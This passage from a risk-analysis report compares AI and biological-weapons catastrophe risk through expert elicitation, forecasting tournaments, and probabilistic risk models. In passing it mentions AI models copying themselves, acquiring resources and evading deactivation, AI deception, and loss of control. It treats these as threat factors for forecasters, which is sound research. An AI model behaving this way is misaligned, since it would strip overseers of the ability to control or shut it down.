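The announcement may also help other people find the weaknesses. The British physicists kept trying for a year because they had seen that the Soviet measurements were possible. A codebreaker who knows that a weakness exists has a similar reason to persist. Leaving out the names of the algorithms makes the hint less useful. Public warnings can have the same effect in biology. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that his group became interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy the weapons were to make.

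Withholding a method also makes it harder for outsiders to check the finding. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that a complete attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers secret keys. A method that only speeds up an attack is harder to judge. Even with a computer-checked proof, experts may have to make sure that it proves the right theorem. A company with a complete attack could convince sceptics without revealing its method by breaking a test key they supply. For a partial weakness, it would probably have to show the method to someone it trusts. Governments played that role in December. After a briefing from the United States, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

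The table gives the likely direction of each effect for AI and for biological weapons. The ratings of the evidence are judgements.

| Effect of secrecy | Technology | Effect on risk | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows development | AI | Lowers it slightly, since staff inside a company can still talk freely | Weak: mainly an analogy with the Manhattan Project |
| Slows development | Biological weapons | Lowers it, though AI may weaken the effect | Moderate: interviews and five programmes, with several possible causes of failure |
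| Hides accidents | AI | Raises it, especially for accidents with no outside victim | Weak: one incident, which became public within weeks |
| Hides accidents | Biological weapons | Raises it, most of all for contagious diseases | Moderate: the denial is well documented, but its effect on later accidents is unknown |
| Changes races | AI | Raises it while luck matters, but can lower it in a close, decisive race | Weak: two models and selected historical cases |
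| Changes races | Biological weapons | Probably raises it by keeping suspicion alive | Weak: the models assume a race that most governments have not joined |
| Keeps methods from spreading | AI | Lowers it until someone else finds the method | Moderate: code is easy to copy, but two companies found weaknesses separately |
| Keeps methods from spreading | Biological weapons | Lowers it slightly now, and more if AI can replace tacit knowledge | Weak: specialists disagree about how much a published paper helps |

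## Asking experts for probabilities

For many quantities in a comparison of AI and biological weapons, the only available estimates are people's judgements. *Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for getting probabilities from people and combining them. It requires panel members to commit to numbers that others can compare and perhaps check later, and it limits the influence of whoever speaks first or is most senior.

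### The procedure

The organiser first chooses a panel whose members know different parts of the problem. A panel on biological weapons might include virologists, historians of weapons programmes and former intelligence officers. Many organisers also invite *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, mostly on politics and economics.

The organiser then writes the questions. Each needs an outcome, a threshold, a date and a rule for deciding later what happened. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says in an interview that his team spent about six months on definitions for one tournament (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

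The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) shows how much the details of a question matter. Experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. The June 2026 US directive on two of Anthropic's models did not count as such a restriction, because Anthropic had already released them.

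Panel members first answer alone, because a respected colleague's early answer can sway the others, and write down their reasons. They then discuss one another's reasons and answer again. In the *Delphi method*, they stay anonymous throughout. Finally, the organiser combines the answers into one estimate, and should also publish their spread.

### Combining the answers

Suppose five experts estimate a probability at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 40%. Their median is 1% and their mean is 9.3%. If the most worried expert moves from 40% to 90%, the mean rises to 19.3% but the median stays at 1%.

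The median protects the result against one careless answer, but it also hides the view of an expert who has noticed a real danger the others missed. The mean is right for someone who thinks each of the five experts is equally likely to be correct. Two organisers could therefore collect identical answers and, if one used the median and the other the mean, publish estimates that differ by a factor of nine.

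Both methods treat all experts alike. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative, *performance weights*, which gives more influence to people who do well on a test. Each expert answers a set of *seed questions*, typically about ten, whose answers the organiser knows and the experts do not. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, with a 5% chance that the truth lies below the low value and a 5% chance that it lies above the high one. The organiser then calculates

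weight ∝ calibration × information

*Calibration* measures how well an expert's stated chances match the results. On ten seed questions, the true answer should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's low-to-high range about once. A well-calibrated expert would miss five or more only about 0.2% of the time, so an expert with that record would get very little weight. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get none. *Information* measures how narrow the ranges are, since anyone can avoid misses by giving very wide ranges.

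Performance weights work best when the seed questions resemble the question being studied. An engineer who has estimated past pipe failures well will probably estimate next year's well too. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the organiser has to assume that skill on ordinary questions carries over to it.

### Questions about investment, secrecy and state action

To find out how a factor affects a risk, the organiser asks the panel the same question under different assumptions. For investment, the panel could estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2040 if computing power for AI research grows tenfold by 2030, and then if it stays level. For secrecy, the panel could compare the risk if developers report dangerous abilities to outsiders with the risk if they stop. For state action, the panel could assume that two major powers go to war, and then that they do not.

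The answers should fit together. If A is the assumption and C the catastrophe,

P(C) = P(C if A) × P(A) + P(C if not A) × P(not A)

An expert who gives A a 25% chance, and puts the risk at 5% if A happens and 1% if it doesn't, should give an overall risk of 2%. If the expert has already said 4%, the organiser can ask which number to change.

An expert's estimate of the risk if governments sign a strict AI treaty reflects both the treaty's effect and the circumstances that led to it. Governments might sign only after a frightening accident, so an expert could reasonably give a higher risk for worlds with a treaty than for worlds without one, even if the treaty itself reduces the risk. To isolate the treaty's effect, the organiser can ask the panel to imagine that a coin toss decided whether governments signed it.

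The Forecasting Research Institute used conditional questions with 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Both groups looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. A war between major powers would have changed the worried group's estimate considerably. The sceptics would have raised theirs to 1% if an independent evaluator found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. They gave such a finding only about a 1% chance.

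The best question they found would have narrowed the gap by only about one percentage point on average. Much of their disagreement was about timing. Over the next 1,000 years, the worried group put the chance of a broader set of terrible AI outcomes at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams from their own group, then joined mixed teams, and finally saw other teams' forecasts. They could revise their forecasts at each stage, and they wrote more than five million words explaining them.

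The organisers promised bonuses for accurate short-term forecasts, but forecasts about 2100 cannot be checked in time to reward participants. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had named slow feedback as one reason why forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject. For the long-term questions, the organisers therefore also rewarded participants for predicting what the superforecasters and experts would say, a method called *reciprocal scoring*. In an earlier test with 1,500 members of the public, people rewarded this way forecast about as well as people rewarded for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no reward. However, that test used short-term questions, and the tournament's main long-term results are the participants' own unrewarded estimates.

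The table gives median estimates for 2100. Rose Hadshar reports the AI figures, and Bridget Williams reports the biological ones in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* Here, a catastrophe means that about a tenth of humanity or more dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left alive.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in the field |
|---|---|---|
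| AI catastrophe | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered-pathogen catastrophe | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural-pathogen catastrophe | 1% | 0.85% |

Both groups thought AI was more likely than engineered pathogens to cause a catastrophe, and more likely to cause extinction. For AI, the superforecasters' median estimates make extinction about a fifth as likely as catastrophe, and the specialists' make it a quarter as likely, so the groups disagreed mainly about whether a catastrophe would happen at all. For engineered pathogens, extinction is a third as likely as catastrophe in the specialists' estimates but only an eightieth as likely in the superforecasters', so they disagreed mostly about how bad an outbreak could get. These ratios are rough because they divide one median by another, and only seven biological specialists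 answered the final survey.

The biological sample was small partly because of how the organisers asked the questions. Participants debating how an engineered pathogen could kill a tenth of humanity might have written down ideas useful to an attacker, a risk researchers call an *information hazard*. The organisers therefore kept these questions, and the matching ones about natural pathogens, out of the main tournament and put them in separate surveys before and after it, asking for numbers without reasons. Fourteen biological specialists answered the first survey and seven answered the second. The table therefore compares AI estimates that went through months of argument with biological estimates that did not.

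Debate between the two groups made little difference to their forecasts. The specialists' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither group materially changed the other's views. They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially about distant dates, when nobody would be around to hold them to their forecasts.

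The main tournament did include questions about who might carry out a biological attack. For attacks killing at least 1,000 people by 2050, the specialists expected two by non-state groups and 1.4 by states, while the superforecasters expected one of each. For attacks killing more than 100,000, however, the superforecasters expected 0.15 by states, about four times the 0.038 they expected by non-state groups. If attacks happen independently, an expected number of 0.15 means about a 14% chance of at least one such attack by a state.

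The specialists' median estimate for these larger attacks was zero for both states and non-state groups. This is hard to reconcile with the 3% chance they gave of an engineered pathogen killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. Williams suggests that they may not have connected the two answers, or may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. Laboratory accidents and the extra 50 years could also explain part of the difference.

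### How accurate the forecasters were

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, including hydrogen from renewable electricity and machines that capture carbon dioxide.

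Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, which supports using a panel instead of a single adviser.

Forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with how worried they were about long-term catastrophe. Weighting forecasters by that accuracy would therefore probably have changed the long-term estimates very little.

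Weighting people by reciprocal scoring would have had a much larger effect. Hadshar reports that the AI specialists who best predicted other people's forecasts gave a 3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all the AI specialists, but there were only five of them. The superforecasters' advantage on this test came from predicting one another, perhaps because many of them had been discussing forecasts together for years. An organiser's choice of skill test may therefore determine the resulting probability.

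The errors about AI progress matter because participants linked faster progress to greater danger. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, but at 1% if AI that could fully replace human labour arrived by 2070. The specialists' estimate rose from 2% to 6% under the same assumption. Many participants would probably have given higher estimates in 2022 if they had foreseen how fast AI would improve.

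### AI and human-caused epidemics

Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a language model could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

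Most participants thought that no model would do this until after 2030, but testing showed that OpenAI's o3 had matched a top team by April 2025. If the annual probability stayed at 1.5% for a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 14%, compared with 3% at the original rate.

The experts were more optimistic about safeguards. They put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting round their models' safety restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The reduction is a guess, since nobody had tested these measures together.

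A model passing the test is not enough reason to put the current risk at 1.5%. The experts had to guess how much a written test reveals about practical work, and a later trial suggests that they may have overestimated this. In the trial, the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks. All of them could use the internet, but only some could also use language models. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the results with forecasts by 77 people.

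| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual share who finished all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the worst predictions, possibly because skilled people forget how hard their job is for a beginner. That would fit the evidence on tacit knowledge. After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate for an epidemic in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their definition of an epidemic also included outbreaks costing $1 trillion.

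The trial is weak evidence of safety. The percentages correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit from AI. It also used models from mid-2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. The forecasters said they would put the risk at about 0.7% if a repeat found a fivefold benefit. A new trial with current models would be more useful than another survey about the old one.

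### What counts as a catastrophe

In May and June 2026, the institute asked a standing panel of AI experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the probability at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, and at 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The experts gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe on that scale from any cause if progress is rapid.

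The other five percentage points cover nuclear war, natural disease and everything else, so they are not an estimate for biological weapons. The 10% may already include the risk from a pathogen made with AI's help. A comparison with the 12% from 2022 doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the two panels had different members and only the newer one was told to assume a pace of progress.

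A Delphi study published in June 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, seems far more alarming. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. Assuming no new safety measures, the experts gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years. Dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, had the highest probability, at 21.5%.

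Most of the difference comes from the definition of catastrophe. In their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues called an outcome catastrophic if it caused more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. A tenth of humanity is about 820 million people, so the death thresholds differ by a factor of about 800. An outcome in the Delphi study could also count as catastrophic without killing anyone. The study's thresholds equate one death with $100,000 in losses, whereas governments in rich countries usually value preventing a death at millions of dollars.

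The 2026 panel shows the effect of the definition within a single group. Its experts gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion by 2050. They gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031, which implies an overall chance of roughly 15% by that date.

| Panel | What counts | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialists, 2022 tournament | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | To 2030 | 0.35% |
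| AI experts, 2026 panel | The same | To 2030 | 0.08% (slow progress) to 1% (rapid) |
| AI experts, 2026 panel | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion | To 2031 | About 15% |
| Delphi study | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or similar intangible harm | Late 2025 to late 2030 | 21.5% |

With the easier definition, the 2026 panel's estimate is 15 to 190 times higher and close to the Delphi figure. The Delphi experts still look somewhat more pessimistic, because their 21.5% estimate was for a single kind of risk, while the panel's 15% covered every AI-driven event. Part of the remaining gap may exist because Saeri and colleagues reported means, which a few very high answers can raise, while the institute reported medians. The Delphi experts also rated only the risks in their own areas of expertise.

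The 18 probabilities cannot be added together because some of the categories overlap and, as Saeri and colleagues warn, the outcomes are probably correlated. For example, an AI system that helps to make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. When the experts assumed "pragmatic" safety measures, only five risks stayed above 10%, and dangerous capabilities fell to 12%. The researchers chose not to specify the measures, so each expert may have imagined a different policy.

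### Who agrees to take part

Karger calls the 2022 experts a convenience sample. About 500 people applied, and those chosen were perhaps younger than most people would expect experts to be. Many had links to effective altruism, a movement that pays unusual attention to the risk of human extinction. Eight of the 14 biological specialists were graduate students. Experts also dropped out more often than superforecasters.

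People who fear a technology are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers, so a panel of risk specialists may overstate them. A panel of people who build the technology could understate the dangers, because their jobs and shares depend on it. An organiser can reduce both biases by inviting a random sample from a defined list, such as everyone who published at certain conferences, and reporting how many refused.

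In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others. Some may be pessimists, or they may believe that the dangers share causes. To compare technologies, it helps to calculate each person's ratio of AI risk to biological risk and then take the median ratio, because a general tendency to give high or low numbers largely cancels out. The institute did something similar in 2026 and found that, with rapid progress, the median expert attributed 67% of all catastrophic risk to AI.

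### Answers near zero

People are bad at telling very small probabilities apart. In a survey linked to the tournament, members of the public gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. After the same people saw a list of rare events with their odds, their median estimate fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

The second answer is not necessarily better. When the researchers removed the lowest odds from the list, several people chose the lowest that remained, perhaps meaning only that extinction was very unlikely. As of 2024, nobody had repeated the experiment with superforecasters or specialists, so the size of the effect on their estimates was unknown. They have more practice with probabilities, but even a much smaller effect could change a ranking.

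Giving people the probability of a comparable event can also improve their estimates. Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing that the chance of death by lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the actual figure of about 1 in 50,000. One case is weak evidence, but organisers can test different ways of asking by using events with known frequencies.

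Rewarding experts for accuracy does not solve the problem. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, penalises a forecaster by the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes the chance is 1 in a million but writes 1 in 10,000 expects an extra penalty, on average, of only about a hundred-millionth of a point. An assessor should therefore read a survey's 0.01% as "far below 1%" rather than as an exact figure.

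### What experts cannot see or discuss

Most academics who study biological weapons have no access to secret intelligence, and officials who do have access cannot explain the reasons for their estimates to an open panel. Similarly, AI employees who have used an unreleased model may be bound by confidentiality agreements. If 30 experts have all read the same public reports, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 30 experts who formed their opinions independently.

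Secrecy also affects which questions an organiser can later check. In 2022, the median forecast among biological specialists was that 10.5 countries would be *thought* to have weapons programmes by 2050, while the superforecasters' median was seven. For individual countries, the organisers planned to ask a panel of experts to settle the question, since the truth might still be secret. These forecasts therefore partly predict future opinion, and a well-hidden programme would not count.

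One solution is to ask two panels the same questions, one open and one of people with security clearances. The cleared panel could publish its median even if it had to keep its reasons secret. But governments may not welcome such a panel. Karger says US intelligence agencies tried crowd forecasting and did not adopt it in their internal reports, although its predictions had been accurate. Analysts had little to gain from making forecasts, and decision-makers wanted explanations as well as numbers.

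Conditional questions can get round part of the problem. Suppose an open panel thinks there is a 20% chance that some country has a large secret biological programme. It puts the risk of a catastrophe over ten years at 1% if the programme exists and 0.1% if it does not. The overall risk is

0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 0.28%

An official who knows the programme exists can use the panel's 1% without revealing anything. An official with good evidence that it doesn't exist can use a figure close to 0.1%.

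## Building a risk model

An expert can put a probability on a catastrophe without saying how it would happen. A *risk model* splits the catastrophe into steps or causes and gives each a probability, so readers can find the ones they disagree with and change them. The resulting estimate is not necessarily more accurate than an expert panel's, because many of the inputs are still judgements.

### Choosing a method

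For *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox collected 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard. They rated the methods on rigour (how well a method uses the limited evidence), uncertainty (how well it handles doubt), accessibility (whether a small research group could apply it) and utility (whether the result helps people choose policies). These are their ratings for seven of the methods.

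| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Simple survey of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured panel, such as a Delphi study | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault tree | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
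| Bayesian network | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting a large scientific model | High | High | Very low | High |

A *fault tree* starts with the catastrophe and works backwards through its causes. If two things must both happen, such as someone wanting to release a pathogen and being able to, the assessor multiplies their probabilities. If either is enough, such as an accident or an attack, the assessor adds them, which is nearly exact when both are small. A *Bayesian network* also records how the chance of one step depends on the others. This lets it handle a cause that affects several steps, but it needs many more inputs. A step with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and a step with ten needs 1,024.

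Beard, Rowe and Fox found no single best method and advised researchers to choose one that suits their purpose and resources. About 45% of their sources relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on AI. Biology has more data, but estimates can still differ widely. Two groups used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from influenza research, multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escapes control. Their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

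### Three estimates of extinction from biological weapons

Millett and Snyder-Beattie used three methods to estimate the risk in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. The first relied on an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100. Spread evenly over 92 years, that is about 2.2 in 10,000 a year.

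Their next estimate starts from a report by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific on risky influenza research. The report put the annual probability that an accident in American laboratories would start a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied by four because they assumed that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. That gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They then assumed that one in 10,000 such pandemics would lead to an existential catastrophe, which gives 1.6 in 100 million to 8 in 10 million a year. They call this last assumption "somewhat arbitrary" and meant it to be very cautious. It also affects the result more than all the laboratory data, since changing it to one in 100 would make the result 100 times higher.

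The third method uses a *power law*, a distribution in which each tenfold rise in harm makes events rarer by a constant factor. If every attack kills at least one person, the probability that an attack kills more than x people is

x^−α

where α is an exponent that researchers estimate from past attacks. For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, Millett and Snyder-Beattie used α = 0.5, so that each tenfold rise in deaths makes attacks about 3.2 times rarer. The chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is then about 14 in a million. They assumed one attack a year, and that a tenth of attacks on that scale would end in extinction, which gives 1.4 in a million a year.

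For war they used α = 0.41, which means that about one war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. With a new war every two years, biological weapons causing a tenth of the most extreme wars, and a tenth of those ending in extinction, the result is

0.5 × 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 5 in 10 million a year

| Method | Annual probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| Survey | About 2.2 in 10,000 |
| Research accidents and misuse | 1.6 in 100 million to 8 in 10 million |
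| Power law, terrorism | 1.4 in a million |
| Power law, war | 5 in 10 million |

The highest figure is nearly 14,000 times the lowest, a span of about four orders of magnitude.

Under a power law with α = 0.5, attacks that are ten times deadlier are only about 3.2 times rarer, so they add about 3.2 times as many expected deaths. Most expected deaths therefore come from the largest and rarest events. The historical record gives some support for this, since most American deaths from terrorism happened on one day, 11 September 2001.

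However, the exponent has to be very accurate. If α is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the terrorism estimate falls about ninefold, to 1.5 in 10 million. These two values are hard to tell apart using the few deadly attacks that have occurred, because 32% of attacks would kill more than ten people if α were 0.5, compared with 25% if it were 0.6.

The assumed attack rate is also doubtful. Millett and Snyder-Beattie rely partly on Gryphon's list of 42 bioterrorism incidents from 1972 to 2014, which includes hoaxes and threats, and only one of those incidents killed anyone. The formula applies to attacks that kill at least one person, so it should use a rate of about one in 43 years, which would cut the estimate to about 3 in 100 million. Even this estimate may be unreliable, because past attacks mostly used agents that do not spread from person to person and so are weak evidence about a contagious one.

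### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks prominent estimates of biological risk are far too high. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) argues that Millett and Snyder-Beattie give little credible support for their figures, and that Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 by 2100 has even less. The power-law estimate for terrorism is about 0.014% over a century, about 240 times lower than Ord's, though Ord's also includes a permanent collapse of civilisation.

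Thorstad points out that Gryphon's thousand-page report never mentions existential risk, and that the largest death toll it models is 80 million. Thorstad argues that engineering a pathogen that could end humanity would be extremely difficult, and that the Soviet programme never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Thorstad also finds almost no support for Ord's separate estimate that natural pandemics have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. Most conceivable events have a far smaller chance of ending humanity, perhaps one in ten billion or less, so anyone who proposes a higher figure should argue for it. Nobody believes, for example, that 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would include an existential catastrophe.

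A reader replied under the post that COVID-19 killed far fewer than 5% of the people it infected, and that a fairer test would imagine 10,000 different natural pandemics, some much more lethal. Another objection was that Thorstad relies on present evidence about amateur biology, although Ord's estimate runs to 2100 and amateurs in 2085 may have far better tools. Millett and Snyder-Beattie had already conceded that their historical models leave out technological progress, which they consider the main source of future risk.

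They also argue that doubt about a very low estimate should usually raise it. Suppose a model gives a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong and the true risk is one in 1,000. The combined risk is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 11 in a million

which is 11 times the model's figure. The arithmetic is correct, but almost all of the answer now comes from two invented numbers, and that is exactly what Thorstad complains about.

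Thorstad is right that Millett and Snyder-Beattie's own assumption that one in 10,000 laboratory pandemics would prove existential is weakly supported, since it has no evidence behind it. The reply about 2085 explains why such evidence is missing but does not supply any. The estimates are therefore unsupported, but this does not show that the risk is tiny, and specialists disagree about it more than Thorstad suggests. The seven who answered the last survey in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median of 1% for extinction by 2100. An assessor should keep the whole range of estimates instead of choosing the model with the most convenient answer.

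### Righetti's model of lone attackers

More steps allow more use of evidence. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the risk that one person or a very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. The model multiplies six inputs:

- the number of people with a given level of education and enough money
- the share who could do the laboratory work
- the share who would also overcome the practical obstacles and avoid the police
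- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release becomes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths
- the number of deaths in such an epidemic

Righetti estimated these from case studies, interviews, a survey and comparisons with other activities. Righetti then repeated the calculation for a future in which AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could do the laboratory work by ten percentage points, AI can also help attackers plan, and nobody adds new safeguards. Six subject experts and five superforecasters made their own estimates. The table gives the middle estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets.

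| | Baseline | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| People able to do it | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Annual probability of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Annual probability of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

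The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the probability rises only sevenfold, mainly because most of the newcomers are non-specialists, who Righetti assumes are less likely to try.

By Righetti's figures, AI help adds 12,000 expected deaths a year and 0.85 percentage points of annual probability. Dividing one by the other recovers the deaths per epidemic:

12,000 ÷ 0.0085 ≈ 1.4 million

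But the model's input for deaths is 2.5 million, probably because it is an average, while the headline results are medians. Righetti's range for deaths runs from 100,000 to 10 million. If it is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the median is 1 million, but a few very deadly cases pull the average up to about 2.7 million.

This matters when weighing costs against lives. If the ranges for expected deaths have the same shape, their averages are roughly 8,000 a year at baseline and 58,000 with AI help. That increase of about 50,000 deaths a year is four times the headline figure, although both come from the same model and inputs.

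The ten-point gain is hypothetical, but the Active Site trial partly tests it. Language models gave novices in the trial no measurable benefit, and a rough 95% interval for the models' effect runs from a loss of nine points to a gain of six. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably did not provide a ten-point gain under those conditions. The test is only partial because Righetti's scenario concerns graduates with about three months, whereas the trial gave novices eight weeks.

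Righetti's result is also far from a global catastrophe, since 1.4 million deaths would be less than 0.02% of humanity. The model leaves out states, and Montague (2023) disputes that most of the danger comes from large numbers of weak individuals. On that view, a highly dangerous agent requires a large research programme, which intelligence agencies have some chance of detecting. The two positions are compatible if lone attackers account for most of the probability of an epidemic and large programmes for most of the probability of a catastrophe, in which case the exceedance curves for the two groups would cross.

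### Models for AI, where nothing has happened yet

AI has never caused a catastrophe, so modellers have no frequency to extrapolate and usually begin by describing how one could happen. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) breaks each of six risks into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is an AI model with dangerous abilities, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass death. The other five risks are cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental harm and geopolitical conflict.

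Chin gives no probabilities, but the pathways are still useful because they separate what testers can measure, which is mostly the hazard, from the later steps that determine how many people die. They also show where an annual probability makes little sense, as with a gradual loss of control, which, unlike a sudden one, may have no single event to count.

Someone then has to quantify the risk in these scenarios. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes borrowing a method from terrorism insurance. The US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, in a scenario that specified the street corner and wind direction. For AI, one team would write equally detailed catastrophe scenarios, and insurance underwriters would estimate how often each might happen and how much harm it would do. Decision-makers would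 combine the results, and the process would then repeat.

Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of. Writing scenarios moves events from the last group into the second. The total harm over a period is

Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

where N is the number of catastrophes, which is random, and each Z is the harm from one of them. The expected harm per year is the frequency multiplied by the average harm. Suppose underwriters consider three AI scenarios, invented here for illustration.

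| Scenario | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| B | 1 in 5,000 | 5 million | 1,000 |
| C | 1 in 20,000 | 1 billion | 50,000 |

Scenario C is the least likely but accounts for 98% of the expected deaths. Overlooking it would have made the total about 46 times too low.

Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently. This seems wise, because anyone who has spent weeks making a disaster believable is a poor judge of how likely it is. Adding detail makes a story more convincing but makes that exact story less probable. The underwriters therefore need to assess the risk of the whole family of similar events, and to check that no two scenarios cover the same events.

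The RAND study of human extinction that Michael Vermeer described in Scientific American worked backwards from that outcome. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025) reports that the study found AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. AI could still do great damage if someone programmed it to, if it had enough access to critical systems and if people let it make decisions.

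Those three conditions look like a simple fault tree. If each has a 10% chance and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.1%. But they may share a cause. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an intense military race, and that each condition has a 64% chance in a race and a 4% chance otherwise. Each condition still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of all three is now

0.1 × 0.64³ + 0.9 × 0.04³ ≈ 2.6%

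This is 26 times higher, although none of the three separate probabilities has changed.

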